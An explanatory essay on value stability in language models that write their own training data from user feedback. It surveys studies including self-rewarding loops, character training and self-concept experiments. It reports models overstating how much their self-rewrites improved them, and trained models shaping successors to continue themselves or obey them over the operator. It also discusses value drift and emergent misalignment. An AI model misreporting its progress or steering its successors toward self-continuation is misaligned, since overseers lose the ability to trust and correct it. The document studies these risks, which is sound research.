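# Value stability in language models that write their own training data from user feedback

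## How a model can write its own training data

A language model produces text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is, using numerical weights set by training. Developers of most chat assistants train and test a model before releasing it, and nothing users type changes its weights until the next release. In a self-training loop, the model writes training examples, a training run fine-tunes it on them (shifts its weights slightly to make similar answers more probable), and the updated model writes the next set. If the examples come from users' reactions, the model keeps changing for as long as people use it. It is an open question whether the model would keep behaving as its developers intended if nobody outside the loop checked it.

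Developers have a practical reason to want such a loop. Users constantly report crashed code or wrong formats, and a model can often correct its answer on the spot. But Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that the correction is lost when the conversation ends. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) is one of several attempts to make such corrections last by training on users' follow-up messages.

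### One round of the loop

1. The model answers users.
2. Users react: they thank it, complain, rephrase the question or leave.
3. The model turns the reactions into training examples, each a question with the answer it now rates as better.
4. A training run fine-tunes the model on those examples.
5. The updated model answers the next users, and their reactions feed the next round.

In a hypothetical case, a man on lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks a health assistant how much ibuprofen he can take for a sore back. The model gives the usual dose and adds a paragraph warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, strain the kidneys, so he should ask a pharmacist first. He replies that the warning was tedious. That evening the model writes a training example from the conversation.

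The model could address the complaint by cutting the warning to one sentence or by giving the dose alone. It can't tell from the complaint which the man would have wanted if he had known more about kidneys. If it writes the dose-only version, and a few hundred other impatient users have led it to write similar examples, training on them makes it more likely to give bare doses to everyone, including people who never complained. When a woman with early kidney disease asks the same question the next morning, she gets a dose without the warning and says thanks, and her thanks becomes material for the next round of training.

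*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) builds a small working loop of roughly this kind. A model of 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempts 30 tasks a day for a simulated user, and a judge picks which attempts are worth learning from. Each night, a run of at most 40 training steps updates an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen base model, and the model starts the next day with whatever adapter results. The model trains mostly on its own attempts, sometimes a second try after a bad one, so it does not compose an ideal answer from a complaint. Nobody appears to have published a run of the whole loop on a frontier model.

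### How the training step works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Its loss, the number that training pushes down, is

loss = −log P(answer | question)

where P is the probability that the model under training gives to the whole answer. The loss is large while the example answer is improbable and falls towards zero as it becomes certain. In the health example SFT gets the question and the bare dose. Nothing in the data marks the longer answer as worse; it loses probability only because the short one gains.

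Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, works from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Here the bare dose would be the preferred answer and the original reply, with its warning, the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log P(preferred)/R(preferred) − log P(rejected)/R(rejected) ] )

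R is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected answer does. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change the weights most.

The reference model limits how far training can move. Older reinforcement-learning methods write the limit out as a separate penalty. They maximise

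average reward − β × KL(P ‖ R)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models spread their probability over the possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty a model can lose its variety and settle on a single high-scoring answer. They then use a known result, that the best model under this objective has the form

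P(answer) ∝ R(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Solving that equation for the reward and putting the result into a standard formula for how likely a person is to prefer one answer over another gives the DPO loss. The loss therefore includes the penalty without a separate term.

By the same formula, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but it doesn't limit the total movement over repeated rounds if R is reset to the latest model each time. Suppose the original model gives a bare dose in 10% of such cases, user reactions give the bare dose a reward advantage of 0.2, and β is 0.1, the value in Kongsilp's nightly runs. A round of training that reaches the optimum multiplies the odds of a bare dose by e², about 7.4, which raises the rate from 10% to 45%. If R remains the original model, further rounds with the same reward leave the rate at 45%. If each round instead uses the latest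 model as R, the odds multiply by e² every time, and the rate reaches 86% after two rounds and 98% after three. These figures are not forecasts, because real runs stop short of the optimum and rewards shift. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that resets its reference model to the latest model each round.

SFT has no reference model by default, but Li and colleagues add one to their method. The method trains a model to imitate how it would have answered if it had seen the feedback. An extra term penalises the updated model for departing from how the frozen original behaves when it hasn't seen the feedback.

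### The choices that define a loop

Loops differ first in who writes the tasks. In the health example, users write them. A model can also write the questions itself, but then it determines the range of topics, and kidney patients may never come up. Self-instruction is the general name for a model writing its own training tasks, principles or example answers.

The answers can be the model's raw attempts or rewrites it makes after a complaint. Rewrites leave more room for the model's own habits to enter the training data. Li and colleagues avoid full rewrites because a model asked to correct one fact may also change the organisation, detail and style, and training would then teach those changes too.

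Then users, a separate judge model or the model itself must select which answers become training data. In practice these roles overlap, because a user's remark like "that was tedious" has to be interpreted before it can guide the selection. Whether a model can judge its own work well enough to do without users or a separate judge is disputed.

The last choice is which weights each round starts from. Continual updates start from the previous round's weights. Restarted updates return to the original weights and carry only the data forward, so anything learned earlier survives only if the data still contains it. The reference model can stay fixed even as the weights change. The starting point can determine the outcome. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) report in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that traits could reliably grow when DPO continually trained a model to prefer its own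 outputs, and that this growth vanished when every cycle started from fresh weights.

### What would count as staying the same

Intended behaviour is what the developers meant the model to do. To measure it, they write test questions, keep them out of training, and decide in advance what a correct answer must contain. For the health assistant, they might write 100 questions that need a warning and 100 that don't, so they can also detect whether the model has started warning about everything. A trait is any measurable tendency, such as flattery, risk-seeking or, in this example, how often the model gives a warning when a question is risky. Over the rounds of a loop, a trait can grow stronger (amplification), stay the same (maintenance) or weaken (decay).

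The trait is then stable if, after every round, it is still within a preset margin of its value at release. Each round has to be compared with release rather than with the previous round. On 100 questions with a true rate of 90%, chance alone moves the score by about three points, so a real loss of two points a round would look like noise every time but add up to twenty points after ten rounds. In a 2023 research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, Pope makes a related distinction between first-order values, meaning how well a model satisfies people's preferences within one interaction, and second-order values, meaning whether it keeps doing so through further learning. Training mostly targets first-order values, so a model could pass every test at release and still have nothing in it that resists change.

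An external check is anything that can correct or stop the loop and that the model under training does not produce, such as human review, a frozen earlier model, held-out tests or outside data. One of the judges that Kongsilp compares fits this definition well. It is a separate model that reads user reactions, and it stays frozen throughout, so the model under training cannot change how it is judged. A DPO reference model that is never updated also fits, but it resists good changes as well as bad ones. User feedback is harder to classify. Users' words come from outside, but if the model under training interprets them, a complaint can correct the loop only to the extent that the model interprets it correctly.

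If the share of warnings does fall, the model may have forgotten that the two drugs interact, or its priorities may have changed. These can be hard to tell apart from scores alone, but asking the model about the interaction directly can help distinguish them. If it explains the interaction correctly when asked but leaves it out when a patient wants a dose, it still has the knowledge and its priorities have changed. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn in sequence, describes work on "spurious forgetting", where performance drops but the underlying knowledge is recoverable. It also cites a benchmark on which training on a series of new tasks eroded safety behaviour along with general ability. Pope sees a common cause in updates that each make sense locally but can compound into a problem that none would have caused alone.

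The change may also be legitimate. The developers may have decided that the warnings were too long and rewritten the test before the model changed, or this one user may want brevity and be entitled to it. Li and colleagues offer a usable rule for sorting such cases. They call a piece of feedback a Fix if every fully adequate answer to the original question must satisfy it, and the model's default should then change. Feedback that picks out only some of the adequate answers is a Spec, a preference that should apply only under the right conditions. Feedback that is ambiguous, irrelevant or in conflict with the task is Null, and the model should learn nothing from it. Under this rule, "keep the warning short" is plausibly a Spec, while "drop the warning" is Null if an adequate answer needs one. The rule depends on what counts as adequate, which a frozen model judges in their system. If the learning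 model judged it instead, the standard could drift along with the behaviour.

A public written standard lets people see which of a model's behaviours are intended. Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing the "constitution" for its Claude models, which it released in January 2026. The document sets out how Claude should behave and what values it should embody (Fortune, 2026). Claude also uses this document, which is separate from the model, to write synthetic training data, including conversations, responses in line with the stated values and rankings of possible responses.

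### Three ancestors

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed that a model could write its own tasks in bulk. They started from 175 tasks written by people. At each step they showed GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, eight sample instructions, six written by people and two by the model, and had it invent more, then write inputs and answers. Simple rules removed near-duplicates and malformed items. They fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on the roughly 52,000 instructions that remained. Its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model that had learned from human-written data. In a sample of 200 examples, an expert found 58% of the answers acceptable and 54% of the examples valid in every part. So a model can learn a good deal from its own partly wrong writing, at least when it is mainly learning to follow instructions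 at all. Self-Instruct has no users, does not select answers for quality, and trains the model only once.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced selection by a model, with the aim of training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers gave a helpful but unguarded model prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, asked it to criticise its own reply against a written principle, and had it revise the reply. They fine-tuned a model on the revisions. A model then chose the better of two replies according to a principle, and those choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, were used to train a preference model that supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained with human labels for harm. A model did the criticism, rewriting and selection, but people chose the principles (about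 ten), wrote the prompts and supplied the helpfulness labels. The researchers did not use reactions from users of a released model, or repeat the whole process with an updated model.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote and scored its own training data. After an initial round of training on human-written examples, it wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The best and worst answers became a DPO pair, and the updated model then wrote and scored the answers for a second round. Over these two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. Its agreement with human rankings rose slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. Average answer length more than doubled, which may account for some of the gain.

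Some of the work stayed outside that loop. A fixed model wrote the prompts, and another company's model, Claude 2, compared successive checkpoints to decide when each DPO run should stop. The scoring instructions covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not harm, and Yuan and colleagues list safety evaluation as future work. The experiment therefore shows a model getting better at answering, by its own judgment, over a few rounds. It did not involve users or measure whether the model's other traits stayed stable.

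### Learning which data to write

In all three systems, people designed the recipe for the training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which the model learns the recipe itself. The model writes text for its own fine-tuning, called self-edits, which sometimes include settings such as the learning rate. SEAL runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, such as a list of the passage's implications. SFT on that text produces a trial copy of the model, which then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop trains the model that writes self-edits on the ones whose trial copies did best, so that over time it learns to write text it can learn from.

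Before any training, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised accuracy only to 33.5%. Accuracy reached 39.7% with added notes from the untrained note-writer and 46.3% with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. After two rounds of the outer loop, it reached 47.0% with the model's own notes. A second test used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each self-edit specified data transformations and training settings from a menu. With the outer loop, 72.5% of self-edits led to a solved puzzle, compared with 20% without it. This test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the puzzles were chosen because a 1-billion-parameter model could solve them with the right settings.

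These results bear on values only indirectly, because SEAL teaches facts and puzzles and nobody measured the model's traits. They do show that a model can learn to write training data that moves its own weights in a rewarded direction. On SQuAD, the model's own data worked slightly better than data written by a stronger model. Whether this ability is beneficial depends on the reward. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined, and nothing in the reward discouraged that.

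SEAL also doesn't use feedback from users. Its reward is based on questions with known answers that are supplied with each passage, and GPT-4.1 grades the replies, so the training signal comes from outside the model. The method is slow because scoring a single self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Zweiger and colleagues regard the dependence on ready-made questions as a limit on scale, and they suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. That would let the method run on any text, but the model would then be writing the questions used to score its own self-edits.

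## The case that a good model will teach itself to stay good

Most of the time, current assistants are polite and reasonably honest, and they do roughly what their developers intended. Optimists therefore expect that if such a model wrote the training data for its own next version, it would write examples of good behaviour, much as a decent person gaining power would work at staying decent. They think reminding the model to stay good would help, but they concede that they can't be sure of their forecast.

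The forecast accounts for attacks in which a user writes a message meant to end up in the training data, such as a fake developer instruction to drop all drug warnings. The proposed defences are practice on such attacks during training, classifiers that catch them, and a special signal that marks the developer's real instructions. A separate classifier is an external check, so even the optimists don't rely entirely on the model to protect its own training data.

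For the forecast to hold, four things must be true:

1. The starting model is good, in the sense that it behaves as its developers intended.
2. The training data it writes express that behaviour.
3. Training on the data preserves the behaviour.
4. Small errors shrink from round to round instead of adding up.

### Whether the starting model is good

Some users report that current assistants invent quotations from a document and, when asked for the source, invent that too. Others rarely see this, and when they do, they think the assistant is confused. In a self-training loop, whether the assistant lied or was confused matters less than whether anyone notices, because the exchange can become a training example if the user believes the quotation and says thanks. A well-intentioned model can therefore still write training examples of behavior its developers don't want.

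A good model may also not behave as its developers intend. A developer may want advertising copy that a strictly moral writer would decline to produce. Or the model may have learned a slightly different meaning of helping people, one that matches the developers' on every question they thought to test. Suppose one health assistant has learned to leave patients satisfied and another has learned to protect their health. The two give the same answers to patients who welcome warnings but different answers to patients who find them tedious, and a loop that learns from complaints will constantly train on cases of the second kind.

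### What models write when they can rewrite themselves

The closest test of what a model would write for its successor uses prompts instead of training. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model reads before a conversation. Every run started from an empty prompt. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one and tested the draft in conversations with a copy of itself that used it. It wrote up what it found, then adopted the draft, discarded it or declared that no further change would help. When it adopted a draft, it left a note explaining the change to the next version. Most runs without such a declaration ended after 20 versions.

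Each model ran three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. One instruction set no goal and told the model it was free to do nothing. Another asked it to make itself happier, and stressed that this meant the model and not the user. The third asked for a better version and let the model decide what "better" meant.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared as values in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were already in the first prompts the models adopted. GPT-4o rarely used the words "honest" or "truth", so its mentions of accuracy and transparency counted as honesty. No model wrote a value that favoured deception, manipulation or power-seeking. A keyword search of all 134 prompts from the runs without a goal found no language of domination or deceit, and the word "harm" appeared only in instructions to avoid it.

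Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts resembled its own direct answers more than they resembled any other model's. This supports the second premise fairly well. When a model can write whatever it likes about how it should behave, it mostly writes down what it already says it values.

The wording was less stable than the themes. In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt at some point lost at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty). The Claude models tended to lose these words by shortening their prompts. In one run under the happiness instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In the model's own tests, this prompt did no worse than a 50-word version, but nothing in it indicates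 that the model should ever refuse a request.

The instruction also changed who the prompts were about. The models mentioned the user in 99% of the prompts they wrote when trying to improve and 31% of those they wrote when trying to become happier. GPT-4o's early happiness prompts stated that an AI doesn't feel emotions as humans do, but by the tenth version the prompt no longer mentioned being an AI. So a model's writing for its successor depends on the goal it is given as well as its existing values. In a loop built on user feedback, that goal would probably be some version of pleasing the user.

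### Telling an improvement from a change

A model that writes its own training data also has to reject bad examples, including ones it has just written. The six models differed far more in this than in the values they stated.

| Model | Runs it declared finished | Drafts it rejected | Blind comparisons: new prompt better / old better / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
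| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 44% | none made |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The last column comes from a check Stroganov ran on the improvement runs afterwards. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model, running on the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. A verdict counted only if the model picked the same answer when the order was swapped.

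GPT-4o almost never stopped making new versions. Stroganov let one of its runs continue to 101 versions. In a sample of 20 changes from across the improvement runs, the judge did not reliably prefer the new answer to the old one in any case. In its fiftieth version, GPT-4o announced a "remarkable evolution" after changing words such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and keeping the same eight sections. GPT-5.1 expressed confidence that it was improving, but its answers got worse by its own standard. Its prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and its judge preferred the old answers, which were shorter and more concrete, more than twice as often as the new ones.

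The Claude models did best, but most of their wins came from the first prompt they adopted. Of their six later changes, two were better, two were worse, and two showed no clear difference. Across all the models, a self-written prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

Part of the problem was how the models tested themselves. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, they never considered that a difference between two answers might be due to chance, and no model ran the same test twice to find out. Of the questions GPT-4o wrote, 78% were routine requests. None involved a crisis, and none had both an innocent and a harmful reading. GPT-4o also held 162 multi-turn test conversations in these runs and never challenged an answer. A health assistant that tested itself this way might never check how it answers a kidney patient.

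These results weaken the finding that values persisted. The Claude models stopped after about three versions on average, so their values had little chance to drift. GPT-4o kept its value words through a hundred versions, but those versions don't seem to have changed how it answered. Neither case shows a model keeping its values while making many changes that affect its behaviour. GPT-5.1 came closest to making such changes, and they were mostly for the worse.

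The weights also never changed. The same trained model, with any hidden instructions its company adds, wrote each new prompt, however odd the previous one had become. In a self-training loop, the model changes every round, so a habit that enters one batch of examples can affect how the model writes the next. Stroganov measured the values stated in the prompts but did not test whether the models acted on them, and did only three runs per condition. The experiment also had no users to complain that warnings were tedious, so none of the six models had that reason to drop them.

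### Turning self-description into training data

Training can erode behaviour that nobody meant to change, as in the benchmark that Hou and colleagues cite, so it isn't obvious that a good model's examples would produce another good model. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that they might, because it describes models whose writing about themselves changed their weights. The study gave 11 characters to three small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the characters were defined by style, such as sarcastic or poetic. One called "flourishing" was candid and put the good of humanity first, and a misaligned one hid harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

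For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and answered questions in character, while the small model answered the same questions normally. They then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the in-character answers to its own.

The small model then wrote about itself. It answered ten prompts about its character, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also played both sides of 2,000 ten-turn conversations. SFT on these 12,000 texts completed the training. The researchers hoped that such texts would add detail to the character beyond what they had written themselves. One Llama model with an easy-going character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The conversations were far more varied than the biographies, and the researchers found that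 this variety made model collapse less severe.

Models describe themselves unreliably, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits the models chose to express. In each test, they told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to reveal its choice. The model then answered an ordinary user question, and a judge model worked out which trait it had picked. The researchers used 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving character, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Traits opposed to that character also fell in the rankings, although the written statements described only the behaviour that the researchers wanted.

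They then tried to break the characters. They told the models, in eight different wordings, to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves, and a classifier tried to identify the character from the answer. Characters that came only from a system prompt often gave way to the standard helpful assistant. The fully trained models held up best on average. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in its ordinary manner, and the trained model had to continue after the user typed "Tell me more". The classifier's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1 called the F1 score, shows how much the self-written texts added:

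| Model | After DPO only | After DPO and self-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Training on self-description made the 11 characters stick on average, and one of them was a saboteur. The technique can entrench a bad character as well as a good one, so it supports the optimistic forecast only if the starting model really is good.

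The classifier also mostly recognises a manner of speaking, and Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. A health assistant could stop giving the kidney warning but stay gentle and caring in every sentence, and this kind of test would probably still score it as in character. One of the paper's results shows that a model can sound more principled without being more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% after it learned the flourishing character, which is supposed to tell hard truths. Llama's score fell three points and Gemma's hardly changed. These scores cover the whole procedure, so the self-written texts may not have caused the drops, and the researchers report no notable loss of ability except in the misaligned character.

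The procedure ran once. People wrote the statements that defined each character, and a separate model demonstrated the character before the small model wrote about itself. In a self-training loop, the small model would write its second biography after training on its first, with no new demonstration of the intended character.

### Whether errors shrink

No model will write perfect examples, so the forecast depends heavily on what happens to small mistakes. Let the error be the gap, in percentage points, between the model's behaviour and the intended behaviour on held-out questions. A simple model of the loop is

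new error = k × old error + e

where k is the share of the old error that survives a round and e is the fresh error that the round adds. Suppose each round adds one point. If k is 0.8, the error never exceeds five points, however long the loop runs. If k is 1, it reaches 20 points after 20 rounds. If k is 1.1, because the model's mistakes make its next examples worse, the error is 16 points after ten rounds and 57 after 20. Optimists often describe good behaviour as a basin, in which a model that strays a little rolls back towards the bottom. In these terms they are claiming that k is below 1.

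A good model may be able to keep itself good because it learns what people consider good conduct from an enormous amount of human writing. It can retain that knowledge even after its behavior gets worse. For example, a health assistant that has stopped warning users about combining two drugs could start again if it compared its new training examples with what it learned earlier about those drugs. A reminder might prompt it to make the comparison.

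The argument against this view is that the world corrects factual mistakes much more readily than mistakes about values. Code based on a false belief crashes. But when an assistant omits a warning about kidney damage, the patient thanks it, and if her kidneys get worse months later, she is unlikely to tell the assistant. If the model's standards have drifted too, nothing in the training loop will reveal the problem.

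Stroganov found some evidence that models are pulled towards a resting point. Runs of the same model ended with more similar sets of value words than runs of different models did, with an average overlap of 0.59 against 0.48, where 1 means identical. The effect is modest, and it pulls the model towards its own habits, so developers can rely on it only as far as those habits match what they intended.

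Self-criticism didn't make a model settle on one persona either. In one happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro named itself the Weaver, then called a tapestry dead because it cannot grow, and became the Gardener. Later it described the Gardener's responsibilities as a burden. It found fault with every version, and personas it had already rejected came back every four or five versions.

These runs can't determine k, because they all began with an empty prompt and no mistake to correct. A direct test would plant a small, known flaw in a model's weights and count how many rounds the loop took to remove it, if it ever did.

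### Passing on an identity instead of the intended behaviour

A model might also preserve itself well and still not do what its developers want. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained several versions of each of five open-weight models. Each version learned a different meaning for the word "I" when the model uses it: its weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Each trained on 1,200 question-and-answer pairs, from which the researchers removed every preference, intention and value judgment. An example could include the claim that the model is its goal and ends when no system pursues that goal any more, but not that this would be bad.

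The models then made choices in hypothetical situations. In one, an operator has asked the model to develop its own successor, which will be more capable, and the model will retire once the successor is running. The model decides how the successor will see itself and whom it will obey. The researchers averaged the answers over the five models:

| What the model learned to regard as itself | Successor is its continuation | Successor obeys the old model before the operator | Successor obeys the operator |
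|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Hao and Ho attribute the pattern to what a successor can inherit. A newly trained model can share the old one's family, goal or preferences, but not its weights or running process.

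In another scenario, closer to a self-training loop, the model prepares its successor's training set from six groups of examples, each teaching a different idea of what a model is. It can keep the shares equal or raise one group to half the set. The trained versions raised the group that matched their own idea in 67% to 88% of answers. Even the version that identified with its running process did so 69% of the time, although no successor could be that process.

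This bears on the biographies in Open Character Training, because a model that writes thousands of texts about its own nature may well make claims about what it is. Hao and Ho got their effects from a tenth as many texts, with every preference filtered out. So a loop could give a model a self-concept that nobody chose, which could then affect what the model writes for the next round. This is still a conjecture, since Hao and Ho had another model write their statements to fixed definitions and never trained a model on its own descriptions of itself.

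Hao and Ho gave all versions the same questions and varied only their training, so the training changed the answers. The effect appeared in all five models. The versions that identified with their family chose continuation in 35% to 60% of answers, against 0% to 19% for the same models without the training. But each answer was a multiple-choice reply to a single message about an imaginary situation. The models had no tools and no real successor, and they couldn't answer by asking the operator what it wanted. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would write such training data, or keep writing it over many rounds. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

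Hao and Ho describe the choice of continuation as going "against the operator's instruction", but their scenario doesn't support that. The operator asks for a successor but doesn't say how the successor should see itself. The training-set scenario explicitly leaves the plan to the model. The results therefore show what models do when the choice is theirs. To test disobedience, researchers would have to tell the models what the operator wants. Discretion is still a concern, because a model that writes thousands of training examples from user feedback has a great deal of it.

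In a final scenario, the model could give its successor its current preferences or different ones. The untrained models nearly always kept the current ones, which is close to what the optimists predict. But when the successor belonged to an unrelated system, they kept that system's preferences too, in 88% to 100% of answers depending on the model. They may just tend to leave settings as they are. The same tendency that helped a health assistant keep its warnings despite impatient patients could also lead it to keep writing examples with the old warnings after its developers decided that they really were too long.

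## The case that it will drift without outside checks

Developers of today's assistants finish safety training before release, so no later training can undo it. A model in a self-training loop keeps training after release, and pessimists think this matters more than how good the model was to begin with. They argue that someone has to maintain its good behaviour for as long as it learns, and that the source of its reward has to keep improving because the model will meet situations nobody planned for. Like the optimists, they admit that their forecast is untested.

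The pessimists' argument has four premises:

1. Once the model is in use, its developers no longer choose its training data.
2. The new data reward something other than the intended behaviour, such as finished tasks or satisfied users.
3. Training on those data also changes behaviour that the data don't mention.
4. The model can't reliably notice the change, because the same training alters the standards by which it judges its next examples.

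If all four premises are true, errors build up until something outside the loop corrects them. In the simple model new error = k × old error + e, the second and third premises make e large, and the fourth pushes k towards 1 or beyond. Optimists can accept most of this argument, but their forecast depends on rejecting the fourth premise.

### How small errors could grow

In their 2023 agenda, "supervising AIs improving AIs", Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler worried more about models that improve their training data than about models that improve training algorithms. They reasoned that a new architecture rarely favours one set of values over another, while data shape behaviour directly. They compared this to people, whose values now change mostly through culture and hardly at all through evolution of the brain.

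One of their examples shows how k could exceed 1. A model cleans up its own training data by deleting texts it finds factually implausible. If it has a slight bias against some group, it deletes slightly more of the texts favourable to that group. The next model trains on what remains, has a stronger bias and deletes more. The same could happen with any mild preference, such as one for short answers about drugs.

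The meanings of words could also shift, which Pope and his colleagues call semantic drift. A model learns what "serious risk" means from human writing. If it then trains for long enough on its own writing, the phrase may cover fewer cases. The health assistant could follow an instruction to mention every serious risk, report that it had done so, and still leave out the risk to the kidneys.

People who expect drift also point to a known weakness of models trained only on human text. These models can go wrong when they continue from their own output, because they have never practised recovering from their own mistakes, and each mistake makes another more likely. Ordinary training also gives models no practice at recovering from a bad round of self-training.

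### Three routes to different goals

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three ways a model that keeps learning while in use could end up with different goals.

Developers could lose control of how the model generalises. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct and add examples of good conduct. Learning on the job is in effect another phase of training, in which the objective is to do well at whatever job the model is given. The essay compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework without obvious signs of AI writing. What a model learns this way may also affect its behaviour outside the job. In earlier experiments, models trained on insecure code misbehaved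 in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

The model could also revise its own aims. Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for an agent coming to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, as when someone starts from common-sense morality and ends up caring only about total welfare. Conflicts between goals could trigger this. A health assistant that tries both to respect patients' wishes and to protect their health will face conflicts between the two every day, and it might resolve them by ranking one above the other. If it writes its own training data, it can make that ranking permanent. The essay concedes that several other researchers doubt that reflection would have this effect, and says that some of the resulting changes would be improvements.

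Values could also spread between copies of a model. Companies run many copies at once, and according to the essay, copies that learn on the job are likely to share memories or even weight updates. The essay discusses Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because a copy that has it also has a reason to pass it on. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to call them up in other chats and to post their defining prompts online. A self-training loop makes this kind of spread easy because all copies of the health assistant would add to the same training set. A habit that pleased users in a few thousand conversations could reach every copy at the next update.

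According to the essay, how serious these risks are depends on whether anything limits how far the model can move from the version its developers tested, and on whether people can read what it has learned. A self-training loop with continual updates does little to limit this movement. What the model learns is partly readable because the examples are ordinary text, although reading them wouldn't reveal everything that training on them does to the weights. The writers are cautiously optimistic that character training will become robust enough for its effects to survive a lot of later learning, and they suggest giving models a small amount of this training every day. Their argument concerns systems that mostly don't exist yet, so it can identify risks but can't show how likely they are.

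### Whether any mind's values can stay fixed

A more general argument is that no mind open to unlimited new evidence can have fully fixed values. Values refer to things in the world, such as patients, pain or consent. A mind that will revise any belief given enough evidence may also revise its idea of what those things are, and the same value will then lead it to act differently.

The essay uses the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity. He then argued that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. A model might similarly start out valuing conscious welfare and later decide that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist. It could then keep caring about the everyday notion, attach the value to something else, or conclude that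 nothing matters. To rule this out, its developers would have to shield some of its beliefs from evidence, and the model could then never correct a mistake in those beliefs.

This is a good argument against a permanent guarantee, but pessimists also need to show that a health assistant will drift beyond its margin before the next outside check. Most of what it learns before then will be about drugs and patients, not the nature of persons. New evidence can also change what an assistant should recommend without changing its values. If a trial showed that ibuprofen was safe to take with lisinopril, an assistant that cared about protecting patients' kidneys would be right to drop its warning against combining them.

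### Whether a model can see a change coming

A model that writes its own training data would do better if it could predict what the data will do to it. Pope and his colleagues proposed to test this by splitting it into five abilities:

- telling its own values from other people's;
- telling its current values from those it may have later;
- recognising events that could change its values or someone else's;
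- predicting how such an event would change its own values;
- judging whether the change would be desirable.

Suppose the health assistant has a batch of new examples, most of which give only a dose. The fourth ability would let it predict that training on the batch will make it warn kidney patients less often, and the fifth would let it see that this is bad. It could then rewrite the batch.

The plan was to write a few good test questions for each ability and have language models generate many more. One difficulty listed in the plan was getting cause and effect right between events and values. Such questions would show how well a model reasons about changes to its values, but someone would still have to train a copy on the batch and count the warnings to check its predictions. GPT-5.1's misplaced confidence in Stroganov's experiment is a reason to doubt such predictions.

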